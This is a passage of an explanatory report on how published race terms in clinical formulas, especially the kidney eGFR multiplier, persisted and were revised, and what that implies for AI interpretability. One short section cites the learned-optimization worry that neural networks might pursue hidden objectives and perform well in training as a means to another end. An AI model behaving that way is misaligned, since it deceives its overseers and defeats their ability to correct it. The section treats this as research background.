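# Does a Readable Decision Rule Get Corrected Faster? The Record of Clinical Formulas and What It Implies for AI Interpretability

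## What it means to read a decision rule, and the steps from reading to correction

A clinical formula is a short calculation that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, into a number that helps a doctor decide what to do next. Developers usually publish these formulas in medical journals, where anyone who can do the arithmetic can check them. Many formulas used in the United States have included a term for the patient's race. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) lists thirteen such tools from eight branches of medicine, including a 1998 osteoporosis questionnaire that adds five points to the risk score of any woman not identified as Black. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) recounts that kidney specialists did not formally examine the race multiplier in their equations until 2020,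 some two decades after it came into use. These terms lasted even though nobody had hidden them. That matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because much AI safety work rests on the hope that people who can read a system will find and fix its faults.

### From patient records to a decision

Most of these formulas began as a pile of old records. Developers gather data on past patients, noting what doctors knew about each one at the start and what happened afterwards. They then run a regression, a statistical procedure that searches for the weights with which a sum of the starting facts best matches the recorded outcomes. In its simplest form the result looks like this:

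score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age in years, or 1 for diabetes and 0 for no diabetes. Each b is the weight, or coefficient, that the regression assigned to that fact, and b₀ is a constant. A *criterion* is a single input or term that changes the output. The *target* is what the developers built the regression to predict, such as death in hospital or failure of a transplanted kidney.

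Race usually entered clinical formulas through a process that Vyas and colleagues call empirically defensible. Researchers checked which patient characteristics correlated significantly with the outcome, and race often did because minority patients in the United States routinely have different outcomes from white patients. The Kidney Donor Risk Index, which the national allocation system adopted in 2014 to predict whether a donated kidney will fail, has a coefficient of 0.179 for donors recorded as African American, compared with 0.126 for high blood pressure and 0.130 for diabetes. The index is the exponential of a sum of such terms, so the race term alone multiplies it by e^0.179, or about 1.2. The regression does not distinguish a biological cause from poorer care, poverty or an accident of the sample.

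A score still decides nothing until someone sets a *threshold*, the value at or above which the doctor acts. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, work through a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the cost of a missed cancer at 95, of a cancer found and treated at 15, of needless surgery on a benign tumour at 5, and of a correct all-clear at 0, where the figures stand roughly for the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness. If the model's probabilities match observed frequencies, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

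t = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + benefit of a true alarm) = 5 ÷ (5 + 80) ≈ 6%

where 80 is the difference between 95 and 15. A threshold that merely minimised the number of misclassified patients would sit at 31% in the same data, because that method counts a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation. The model catches 98% of the cancers at the lower threshold and 88% at the higher one, with every coefficient unchanged. So a person who has read all the weights has not yet read the whole decision rule, meaning the fixed procedure that runs from the facts of a case to a score, a classification or an action.

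### Four things that may or may not be readable

In this report, a decision rule is *legible* if anyone with ordinary training can read its inputs, weights and arithmetic and recompute the result. This is narrower than "transparent", because someone who can read the rule may not be able to see what its target is, why the developers included each term, or what the rule does to people. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) makes a similar distinction for machine learning. It asks designers to disclose a system's goal, how they translated that goal into something measurable, and the evidence of how well the system performs, because an account of which features drove one decision leaves all of this out.

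A rule's target, the variable it predicts, is often stated openly but still easy to overlook. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that lenders who predict "default" must first decide how many months of missed payments count as one, and different choices can widen or narrow the gap between groups. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) traces the difficulty to the everyday work of turning a vague aim into a variable that a model can predict. Institutions may measure that variable less accurately for some groups than for others. The best-known case in medicine is a commercial tool that predicted the cost of care when its users wanted to know who was ill.

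The reasons for a rule's terms are even harder to find. The American Heart Association's score for patients admitted with heart failure adds three points for anyone identified as "nonblack", and more points mean a higher predicted risk of death. The scoring sheet shows the points but not the reason for them. Vyas and colleagues found no rationale from the association for those points, and none from the developers of the kidney donor index for theirs. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons acknowledged that it did not know the mechanism behind the differences its surgical risk calculator adjusted for. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, suggest as a possible explanation for the heart failure score that Black patients may have needed better access to specialists than most to reach the wards that supplied the data, and so may have been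 healthier than Black patients elsewhere. If that is right, the score could underestimate the risk of death for Black patients in a hospital that serves the poor.

As Selbst and Barocas (2018) point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describing a model's rules is different from explaining why the rules are what they are, and neither shows that the rules are justified. They argue that explaining the rules requires looking at how people developed the model, including the options they considered and dropped.

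A rule's effect on people is the hardest thing to see from reading it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a health service allots its limited number of home nurses by points. Patients get two points for each hospital admission in the past year and one point for being over 75, and anyone with four or more points gets a nurse. This rule is easy to apply. Now suppose a river divides the town, the hospital is on the east bank, and 100 severely ill people aged 75 or under live on each side. In the east, 60 of them had two or more admissions last year. In the west only 30 did, because the journey is long and people stay home when they get worse. The rule therefore sends nurses to 60 sick people in the east and 30 equally sick people in the west. It doesn't mention the river, and reading it can't reveal the numbers 60 and 30. Finding them takes an *outcome audit*, which compares a rule's outputs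 with what happened to people in each group and doesn't require access to the formula.

A term can also look alarming on the page but do some good. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied a model of colorectal cancer risk in which the quality of recorded family history varied by race. Adding a race term improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. The size of a term can also mislead readers about how much it affects decisions. Coots and colleagues built an illustrative diabetes model with and without race, and both versions gave 94% of people the same screening advice. Most of the rest had risks so close to the threshold that screening made little difference to their expected welfare.

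### A criterion is not an objective

A *race coefficient*, a term that changes a formula's result according to the patient's recorded race, is strictly a criterion rather than an objective, even if it is harmful. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The paper gives a bottle cap as an example of something that isn't an optimizer, since it keeps water in the bottle only because a person designed it to. A kidney formula isn't one either, because it just multiplies some numbers, without any search.

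The search took place earlier, when the developers ran the regression to reduce the error in predicting the target. Hubinger and colleagues call the aim of such a fitting process the "base objective", and they call the problem of closing the gap between that objective and what the designers wanted "outer alignment". A badly chosen target is a clear example of that gap. So if anything in the clinical record comes close to a harmful objective, it is a target such as cost, not a multiplier for race. The difference affects how developers correct a formula. They can delete or re-estimate a criterion, but to fix a bad target they must decide again what they want to predict and find data that measure it.

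The distinction also limits what we can learn about AI from medicine. The main worry in that paper is that neural networks may come to run their own searches, guided by objectives that no programmer wrote down, and possibly perform well in training as a means to some other end. No clinical formula does this, and a formula gives the same answer whether or not anyone is inspecting it. The history of clinical formulas therefore offers evidence about faulty criteria and faulty targets, but little about concealed goals.

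### The claim, taken step by step

Interpretability methods make the workings of an AI model understandable to people. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that many of the risks of generative AI follow from its opacity and would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models. He adds that opacity makes it hard to find firm evidence of danger and to rally support for countermeasures. He compares reading a model to a medical scan that doctors use before and after treatment, and does not say that reading is enough by itself.

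The testable claim is that people correct a faulty criterion or target sooner when they can read the rule that contains it. Reading leads to correction only if six things happen.

| Step | Delay | What has to happen | What legibility contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | d₁ | Someone looks at the terms, weights and target | Makes it possible |
| Recognition | d₂ | A reader judges that something there is a fault | Puts the item in view |
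| Showing harm | d₃ | Someone ties the fault to worse results for people | Lets outsiders recompute scores, if they have patient data |
| Replacement | d₄ | Someone builds an acceptable rule without the fault | Shows which part to change |
| Authority | d₅ | A body with the standing to adopt the new rule does so | Nothing directly |
| Use | d₆ | Laboratories, software vendors and clinicians switch over | Nothing directly |

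The total delay is the sum:

D = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆

The *revision lag*, the time from a rule's publication to its official replacement, covers the first five terms. The first published objection comes at about the end of the second. The steps can overlap, since one team may work on a replacement while another is still measuring harm, and the sum is then longer than the actual wait. But the rule is corrected only if every step happens.

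If, to use made-up figures, a hidden rule takes 4 years to read and the remaining steps take 8, 3, 2, 1 and 4 years, correction takes 22 years in total. Publishing the rule on the first day would leave 18, so even perfect legibility would shorten the delay by less than a fifth. It could shorten the delay much more only if it also sped up recognition, which is the longest step in this example at 8 years.

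A reader may or may not recognize a problem in a decision rule, depending on what they already know. Darshali Vyas told ACP Hospitalist (2021) that her medical school had taught race as a social construct without a genetic basis, and that questions arose when she reached the wards and saw race used as an input to many different tools. Earlier trainees could see the same inputs. Selbst and Barocas argue that readers rely mostly on intuition to recognize a problem. When a model of pneumonia risk counted asthma as protective, doctors knew at once that something was wrong (asthmatic patients had done well because they came in early and got prompt care). If the model had instead relied on a history of skin cancer, readers would have had no intuitive explanation for why that was right or wrong. Even so, people can begin to debate a model's reasoning only if the model is legible, as the legal scholar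 Pauline Kim, whom they quote, observes.

A rule may also go uncorrected long after one reader has recognized the problem. The STONE score, a 13-point scale for predicting kidney stones, appeared in 2014 and gave three of its points for being "nonblack". By 2016 another group had tested it on new patients and found that the race item did not predict stones. The item was still in the score when Vyas and colleagues listed it in 2020. Reading the rule, recognizing the problem and gathering much of the evidence had taken two years, and something else caused the delay after that.

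*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) adopts Metcalf and colleagues' view that accountability needs someone who supplies information, a forum that evaluates it, and consequences that follow. Publishing a decision rule supplies the information, but *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) credits Ananny and Crawford with showing that transparency alone is not enough. In American medicine, the forum and the consequences are spread across several groups. A summary from the California Health Care Foundation says responsibility for these tools is split among clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and payers, which makes joint action difficult and lets old tools persist. *Race-based algorithms to guide care are difficult to change*, a notice from AONL, an association of nursing leaders, reports that volunteer medical trainees often take on the work of removing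 them.

### Why the comparison needs hidden rules

Published formulas kept disputed terms for decades, so being able to read a rule is not enough to get it corrected quickly. This does not yet count against legibility, because the same faults might have lasted even longer in a rule that nobody could read. Only a comparison with hidden rules can settle that. There is some reason to expect that hidden faults would last longer. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, warn that proprietary tools make it harder for clinicians, patients and regulators to challenge biased results, and let developers claim neutrality while hiding their assumptions. However, an audit of outcomes can reveal faults in a hidden rule without anyone reading it.

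Readable and hidden rules are hard to compare fairly. People could list the race terms because they could read the formulas, whereas a fault in a hidden tool enters the record only after somebody finds it. A tally of known cases leaves out hidden faults that nobody has found yet, however long they have lasted, so hidden rules look quicker to correct than they are. The faults also differ in kind, since a published formula tends to be criticized for its criteria and a hidden tool for its target or its results. "Hidden" also covers two situations. A company may keep a simple formula secret, in which case disclosure would make it legible, or a model may be so complicated that a reader can learn almost nothing from its billions of published weights. Most clinical cases are of the first kind, while large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, are of the second. Experiments avoid the problem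 of unfound faults because researchers can plant the fault and decide who may look inside, but they leave out the professional societies, vendors and payers on whom the last two steps depend.

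## The kidney function formula and its race multiplier, 1999 to 2021

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, scaled to a standard body size. *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values* (Levey, Coresh and colleagues, 2006) puts the rate at about 130 millilitres a minute for healthy young men and 120 for healthy young women. Guidelines define a rate below 60 for three months or more as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly takes hours, because staff must inject a tracer and track it through the blood and urine. For everyday care, doctors use an estimate, the eGFR, calculated mainly from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up as the kidneys fail. In Undark's *Can an Equation to Help Determine Kidney Health Be Racist?*, the kidney specialist Crystal Gadegbeku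 cites a 2010 estimate of at least 280 million creatinine tests a year.

Creatinine is an imperfect guide to kidney function because its level depends on how much the body makes as well as how fast the kidneys remove it, so two people with equally good kidneys can have different levels. The estimating equations account for this by including patient characteristics that correlate with creatinine production, and for two decades race was one of them.

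### The two equations

An early formula, from the 1970s, drew on data from 249 white men. Its main successor came out of the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) Study, a trial of low-protein diets and strict blood pressure control. The nephrologist Andrew Levey was lead author of the paper that introduced it, *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999). His team took 1,628 patients with kidney disease, ran a regression on 1,070 of them and tested the result on the other 558. The first version used six variables and multiplied the estimate by 1.18 for Black patients. Laboratories took up a simpler version with four variables, which in its later, recalibrated form reads:

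eGFR = 175 × Scr^(−1.154) × age^(−0.203) × 0.742 [if female] × 1.212 [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre of blood. Its negative exponent makes the estimate fall as creatinine rises. Because of the age term, an 80-year-old's estimate is about 87% of a 40-year-old's at the same creatinine level. The last two terms lower the result by about 26% for women and raise it by about 21% for Black patients. They are multipliers because the team ran the regression on logarithms, and adding to a number's logarithm multiplies the number.

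Only 197 of the 1,628 patients were African American. Levey and colleagues, who developed the formula, later wrote that study staff had assigned ethnicity without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021), and Undark instead describe the race term as self-identified. The developers' account is probably more accurate because they were closer to the data. Under either account, doctors could see the multiplier to three decimal places but could not tell from it how the study had decided which patients were Black.

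The MDRD equation gave estimates that were too low for people with fairly healthy kidneys. To fix this, a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a new equation in 2009. It pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, nearly a third of them Black, and tested the result on 3,896 other people, of whom about a tenth were Black. The equation is:

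eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Here κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. Min and max pick the smaller and the larger of the two values in the brackets, so one of the two terms always equals 1. As a result, the curve slopes gently when creatinine is low and steeply when it is high. The new equation kept the race multiplier but reduced it to 1.159. Guidelines recommended this equation or one equally accurate, though Delgado and colleagues report that the older equation remained the most common in American laboratories more than a decade later.

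### The muscle-mass explanation

The multiplier came from data in which Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation without a race term would have underestimated their kidney function. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. The CKD-EPI group treated age, sex and race as stand-ins for influences on creatinine other than kidney function, and named muscle mass as the main one.

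The evidence for the muscle-mass explanation was thin. Undark traces it to three older papers. In one, from 1978, researchers measured the chests and upper arms of 242 Black and white children with tape and calipers. In 2008 Chi-yuan Hsu, a nephrologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and his colleagues studied nearly 3,000 dialysis patients, about half of them Black, and found that muscle mass could not account for the racial difference in creatinine. Hsu's work also linked higher creatinine to a larger share of African ancestry, though he says nobody knows why. The National Kidney Foundation's website still gave the muscle-mass explanation in October 2021, on a page that the foundation's chief medical officer then called outdated.

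### How an estimate of 18 became 20.9

The multiplier mattered most near a threshold. Take a 59-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.5. If he is not Black, the 2009 equation gives:

141 × (3.5/0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^59 ≈ 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6607 ≈ 18.0

If he is Black, the result is 18.0 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9. The 1999 equation also gives 18.0 without its multiplier, which is larger, and 21.8 with it. Patients can join the waiting list for a kidney transplant once their score is 20 or below, according to an article UCSF posted in July 2020. Time on the list counts heavily towards who gets a kidney. A Black man could therefore be unable to start accruing waiting time when a non-Black man with identical blood tests could. The national transplant network later told hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black patients had lost in this way.

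The same thing happened to any Black patient whose estimate without the multiplier lay between about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159) and 20. Suppose a patient's adjusted estimate falls by 3 points a year. When his unadjusted estimate reaches 20, his adjusted estimate is still 23.2, so he qualifies about 13 months later than he would have without the multiplier. In Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; 'more work ahead'* (2021), Cynthia Delgado, a nephrologist who went on to lead the national review of the equations, asked whether doctors would have sent such patients for transplant evaluation if the coefficient had not existed.

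Whether the equation put the man in the example at an unfair disadvantage depends on his true GFR, as measured directly. If it was 20.9, the estimate with the multiplier was right and the estimate of 18 was wrong. The later dispute over accuracy was about whether the multiplier brought estimates closer to measured GFR.

### A term in plain view

The abstract of the 1999 paper listed "nonblack ethnicity" among the factors associated with a lower GFR. Within three months, Sadovsky told family doctors in the digest *Tips from Other Journals* that laboratories could use the equation if they had the patient's age, sex and ethnicity. By January 2009, a page from the US government's kidney disease education programme (NKDEP) gave the whole formula, ending in "1.212 if African American". The National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* page did much the same.

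Both doctors and patients could see the race multiplier in test results. Delgado and colleagues report that almost every clinical laboratory in the United States gave two estimates with a routine blood panel, one for African Americans and one for everyone else. A magazine article from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston describes a healthy white woman who logged in to read her test results in July 2012 and found, in small print, an instruction to multiply by 1.21 if the patient was Black. She wondered why the result would differ only for Black people, and who decided who was Black.

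Many specialists saw the same line for years and overlooked it. Mallika Mendu, a nephrologist at that hospital, learned the adjustment as a medical student in 2004, saw it again as a resident and fellow, and says she didn't question it. Her view changed when she tried to explain the adjustment to her own patients. Rachael Lucatorto, who helped run a residency programme at the University of California, Davis, told Undark she was embarrassed not to have noticed the problem before a student described it in 2020.

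### From objections to hospital policy

Early objections to the race term, and studies that cast doubt on it, did not change what laboratories reported. It is hard to say when the first objection appeared. Hsu's 2008 study contradicted the usual reason for the term but did not recommend removing it. Vanessa Grubbs, a nephrologist at UCSF, said in 2020 that people like her had been talking and writing about the issue for well over a decade, which would put the earliest objections before 2010. By 2013, researchers who tested the equations on Europeans of African descent had found reason to use a smaller multiplier than the American one. According to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) equations in Black adults*, the adjustment's usefulness outside the United States is unclear. Staci Leisman, a nephrologist at the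 Mount Sinai medical school in New York, began giving a lecture on whether mathematics can be racist after a student challenged the formula in class, and by 2020 she had been giving it for five or six years.

A student's question in a Harvard classroom led a Boston hospital to change how it reported kidney function. According to *Confronting race in diagnosis*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, Melanie Hoenig was teaching kidney physiology to first-year students in 2015 when one of them, Cameron Nutt, asked why the formula's race term made kidneys look healthier in the group with the highest risk of kidney failure. (The Brigham article dates the class to 2016.) Two classmates, Danika Barry and Leo Eisenstein, also had doubts, and Eisenstein later co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*. Hoenig could not give an answer that satisfied her, and she arranged for the students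 to meet the kidney specialists at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, where she also practised, and the pathologists who ran its laboratory. In March 2017 the hospital stopped reporting the higher figure for Black patients.

Other institutions followed slowly. In 2019 UCSF and Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital replaced the adjustment for race with one for muscle mass, which had been the old explanation for the race adjustment. Petitioners later asked for the muscle adjustment to be removed too, saying it had no scientific basis. At the University of Washington, Naomi Nkinsi, one of five Black students in a class of about 100, objected during a lecture. She asked her classmates whether a kidney from a white donor would become Black once it was inside her. The university set up a working group of students, nephrologists and social scientists. The group took more than two years, and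 the university dropped the race term on 1 June 2020. Students at Vanderbilt, who had asked the Harvard group for advice, also needed nearly two years.

Hospitals began to move faster during the protests against racism in the summer of 2020. Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that includes Mendu's hospital, dropped the multiplier in late June. At Mount Sinai, a student petition had gathered more than 1,600 signatures by midsummer, and the hospital dropped the multiplier on 8 December. UC Davis followed in May 2021. On 2 July 2020 the two leading American kidney organisations, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, announced a joint task force on the multiplier. Even then, Grubbs said she would be surprised to see substantive change across medicine.

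### The case for keeping the multiplier

The defenders of the race term included people who had built the equations. They argued that the equation exists to predict measured GFR, and in the data Black participants had a higher measured GFR than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. Without the multiplier, Black patients would get the estimate that fits everyone else. Levey and his co-authors wrote in August 2020, in a passage the AAMC article quotes, that this would produce "a systematic underestimation of measured GFR in blacks". Researchers had also validated the 1999 equation, with its race term, in a separate study of African Americans with kidney disease and high blood pressure.

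An estimate that is too low can do harm, because doctors stop or reduce many drugs when kidney function looks poor. Lesley Inker, a nephrologist at Tufts who helped develop the 2009 equation, gave the example of metformin, a cheap diabetes pill. A patient who stops it unnecessarily may end up on insulin, which costs more and has its own side effects. Undark describes an August 2021 study of 340 Black patients in which estimates without the race term could have led doctors to give too little chemotherapy, or none. Another study found that about 2% of Black people accepted as living kidney donors might no longer qualify, which could reduce the supply of kidneys.

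The defenders also doubted that the multiplier explained much of the gap in care. Even before laboratories widely used eGFR, Black Americans tended to see kidney specialists late. Delgado and colleagues, writing for the task force in 2021, accepted that nobody had yet conclusively traced any disparity in health or care to the multiplier.

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, makes the strongest fairness argument for the old equations. Williams argues that they led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same directly measured GFR. On this view, the multiplier made treatment equal, and a formula that omits race leads to different treatment for equally sick patients. Zink and colleagues similarly found that a race term can correct for data whose meaning differs between groups.

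MDedge's *Dropping race-based eGFR adjustment gains traction in U.S* reports that Levey and his co-authors wanted some changes. They proposed that doctors tell patients about the use of race, make allowance for people who decline to identify their race, share decisions with patients, and use cystatin C more often. Cystatin C is a protein that most cells release and that can serve in place of creatinine.

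### The reply

Critics first replied that race was too imprecise a category for this purpose. Thomas Sequist, who led the change at Mass General Brigham, pointed out that the developers had studied a few thousand people and that doctors now applied the formula to millions, using a crude split into Black and not Black. An average difference between groups gives doctors little information about a particular patient, and no basis for deciding whether to apply the multiplier to someone with one Black parent. Gadegbeku added that clinicians often assume a patient's race from appearance.

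Nutt, by then a resident at Brigham and Women's Hospital, joined Mendu and her colleague Salman Ahmed there in counting the patients whom the multiplier affected. They reviewed the records of more than 56,000 people with chronic kidney disease, of whom 2,225 identified as Black or African American. Without the multiplier, 743 of the 2,225, a third, would have moved to a more severe stage of the disease, and 64 of the 743 would have met the criteria for referral to a transplant programme. Doctors had not referred, evaluated or waitlisted any of the 64. Some of them might have missed a referral anyway, so 64 is an upper limit on how many missed one because of the multiplier. The hospital system changed its policy on the basis of the preliminary results.

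The national figures were much larger. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deleting the coefficient would put another 981,038 Black adults below an eGFR of 60, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%. Critics of the coefficient saw nearly a million people who might get earlier treatment, while defenders saw many healthy people with a false diagnosis. Mendu told MDedge that she would rather diagnose too many patients than diagnose them too late. As with the choice of a threshold for ovarian tumours, people have to judge which error does more harm, because no coefficient can settle that question.

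The CKD-EPI researchers tested the accuracy of the equations on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from twelve studies that had measured kidney function directly. The table gives the median error in each group and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, other participants | Within 30%, Black / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% / 89.5% |
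| The same with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C alone, no race term (2012) | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% / 88.9% |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race (2021) | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% / 90.8% |

The defenders were right about simple deletion, which is what Beth Israel and several other hospitals had done. It replaced an estimate for Black participants that was 3.7 too high with one that was 7.1 too low. The overestimate disappeared when the team allowed for differences between laboratory methods, but the gap between Black and non-Black participants remained. The share of Black participants with an estimate within 30% of the truth barely differed between creatinine equations. A separate study by Hsu and his colleagues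 was less reassuring about creatinine. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, reports that they found larger errors and poorer accuracy once they removed race. Both teams concluded that cystatin C could give accurate estimates without race.

The critics had better evidence on the patients who worried them most. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race With Time to Eligibility for Kidney Transplant* studied Black patients with a measured GFR between 15 and 45, the range in which transplant referral and waitlisting happen. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8. The 2009 equation gave an average of 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it, so removing the multiplier reduced the error in the average from 3.1 too high to 1.7 too low.

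These results come from very different groups of patients, which explains why they look contradictory. Black participants in the CKD-EPI test had an average GFR of 84, close to normal. In that group, the error was roughly 4% of true kidney function with the multiplier and 8% without it. In the sicker group, it was about 10% with the multiplier and 5% without. The fixed multiplier made estimates more accurate on average for people with fairly healthy kidneys and less accurate for those approaching a transplant.

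The reply to the objection about drug doses was that no creatinine equation is accurate enough for a high-stakes decision. Inker herself noted that experts had recommended a further test for such decisions for a decade. That answers the objection where a second test is available, but a cystatin C test costs more than a creatinine test, and its results can take days instead of hours.

### The task force and the new equation

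The task force included Inker and Nwamaka Eneanya, lead author of a 2019 commentary arguing for rethinking the race term. Patients, a pharmacist and a laboratory specialist were also members. Members stated their leanings at the first meeting, heard testimony in confidence and met weekly by video. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *Removing Race from Estimates of Kidney Function* (2021), the two organisations declared in March 2021 that race modifiers should not be in the equations, though they had not yet chosen a replacement. The American Society of Nephrology (2021) reports that the group identified 26 ways of estimating GFR and narrowed them to five. As Mohottige and colleagues describe, it judged them on accuracy, consequences for care and practical matters such as whether laboratories could run the test.

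On 23 September 2021 the task force recommended that all American laboratories switch to a new creatinine equation:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

The values of κ are unchanged, and α is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. The 59-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 gets an eGFR of 19.3 whatever his race, and can join the waiting list. Without a race term, the regression fits a single curve between the two groups' values, so estimates fell for Black patients and rose for everyone else. The CKD-EPI group projected that the number of people with an eGFR below 60 would rise from 2.08 million to 2.72 million among Black adults and fall from 14.75 million to 11.34 million among other adults.

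The new equation's weakest point is that its typical error differs more between Black and other participants, by 7.6 points compared with 3.2 before. Williams objects that the change would remove a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black, though the CKD-EPI group's own figures imply about 3.2 million. The task force accepted some loss of accuracy to get a single formula for everyone, and it urged laboratories to use cystatin C more often, which reduces the loss.

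### Where the time went

The revision lag was twenty-two and a half years for the 1999 equation and twelve years for the 2009 equation. Almost none of that time was needed to find the race multiplier, since family doctors had a summary that mentioned it within three months.

In 2019 the Brigham team began studying whether the multiplier harmed patients, and by June 2020 it had evidence of harm that could change policy. This was easy to do because the multiplier was published. At any time since 1999, anyone with patient records could have divided it out and counted who crossed a threshold.

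The developers of the 2021 creatinine equation used data from the same 8,254 people as the 2009 one and ran a new regression without race. They could have done this twelve years earlier, although defenders of the multiplier kept asking for more research. A cystatin C equation with no race term had existed since 2012, but few laboratories offered the test. Funding for better markers came late. The National Institutes of Health rejected a 2019 grant application from Inker's team to study other substances and other populations. The team applied again with more emphasis on the problem of race and received $800,000 in December 2020. The official review was faster, with a final recommendation less than fifteen months after the task force was announced.

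Recognizing the fault took most of the two decades. Some people saw it early, by Grubbs's account before 2010, but those who could commission a new equation did not treat the multiplier as a fault until 2020. They had a respectable reason, since a specialist who checked the multiplier against the quantity the equation was meant to predict would have found that, on average, it made the estimate more accurate. To see a fault, a reader had to ask other questions, such as who counted as Black, or what happened to a patient whose estimate came out at 20.9.

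## Lung and childbirth formulas: why readers disagreed about whether the race term was a fault

Readers could see the race terms in two common formulas, one for lung function and one for childbirth after a caesarean, and could work out their size, but they still disagreed about whether the terms were faults. Kidney specialists could check their race multiplier against a direct measurement of kidney function, but doctors had no equivalent check for these terms. The lung formula predicts how much air a patient would breathe out if healthy, which nobody can measure in someone who may be ill. The childbirth formula predicts whether labour will end in a vaginal birth, which depends partly on what the hospital staff decide to do.

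### Measured and predicted breath

In spirometry, a lung test, a patient takes the deepest breath they can and blows it into a device that records the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume (FVC). Taller people have larger lungs and older people have weaker ones, so the raw volume means little by itself. Laboratories compare it with the volume that a *reference equation* predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. "Healthy" here means a non-smoker with no breathing symptoms or diagnosed lung disease. For decades, the prediction also depended on the patient's race.

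Doctors can calculate the measured volume as a percentage of the predicted volume, or check whether the result is below the *lower limit of normal*, which by convention is the value that 5% of the healthy group fall below.

*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the official statement of the American Thoracic Society (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a 40-year-old man, six feet tall, who blows out 3.50 litres in the first second. Whether this result is normal depends on which group of healthy people the laboratory compares him with. The equation for white patients predicts 4.50 litres with a lower limit of 3.56, so his result, 78% of the prediction, is abnormal. The equation for African Americans predicts 3.84 litres with a lower limit of 2.95, so the same result, now 91% of the prediction, is normal.

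### From Cartwright to a global equation

The claim that Black people have weaker lungs is older than any reference equation. In the 1840s the British physician John Hutchinson, who invented the spirometer, sorted his measurements by occupation. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor in the American South who defended slavery, built his own spirometer, sorted people by race, and reported a 20% deficiency in Black people. After the Civil War the astronomer Benjamin Gould measured Black and white Union soldiers and offered little explanation for the difference he found. He did not mention that formerly enslaved soldiers had lived with worse food, more crowded camps and more tuberculosis. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential life insurance company, cited lung capacity as proof that Black people were physically inferior.

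Critics disputed these claims at the time. James McCune Smith, the first African American physician, proposed climate as an explanation in Cartwright's time. The mathematician Kelly Miller replied to Hoffman that conditions in crowded cities after emancipation had harmed Black people's lungs. Horsfall and colleagues recount that doctors gave these critics little attention.

The modern adjustment comes mainly from a 1974 study of asbestos workers in Louisiana. Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill measured 244 men without symptoms, found lower average lung volumes among the Black men, and published a correction factor of 13.2%. They argued that the Black and white workers lived and worked in similar conditions. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reasoning that social or economic factors might have contributed, but that the difference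 turned up so consistently that "these factors may be unimportant". This inference is weak because poverty would also produce a consistent difference if Black people were poorer than white people in every place researchers studied.

But the same study also found that Black and white men needed the same breathing capacity to reach a given level of exercise. A man with less breathing capacity could therefore do less work whatever his race, which suggests that judging his fitness for a job didn't require a racial adjustment.

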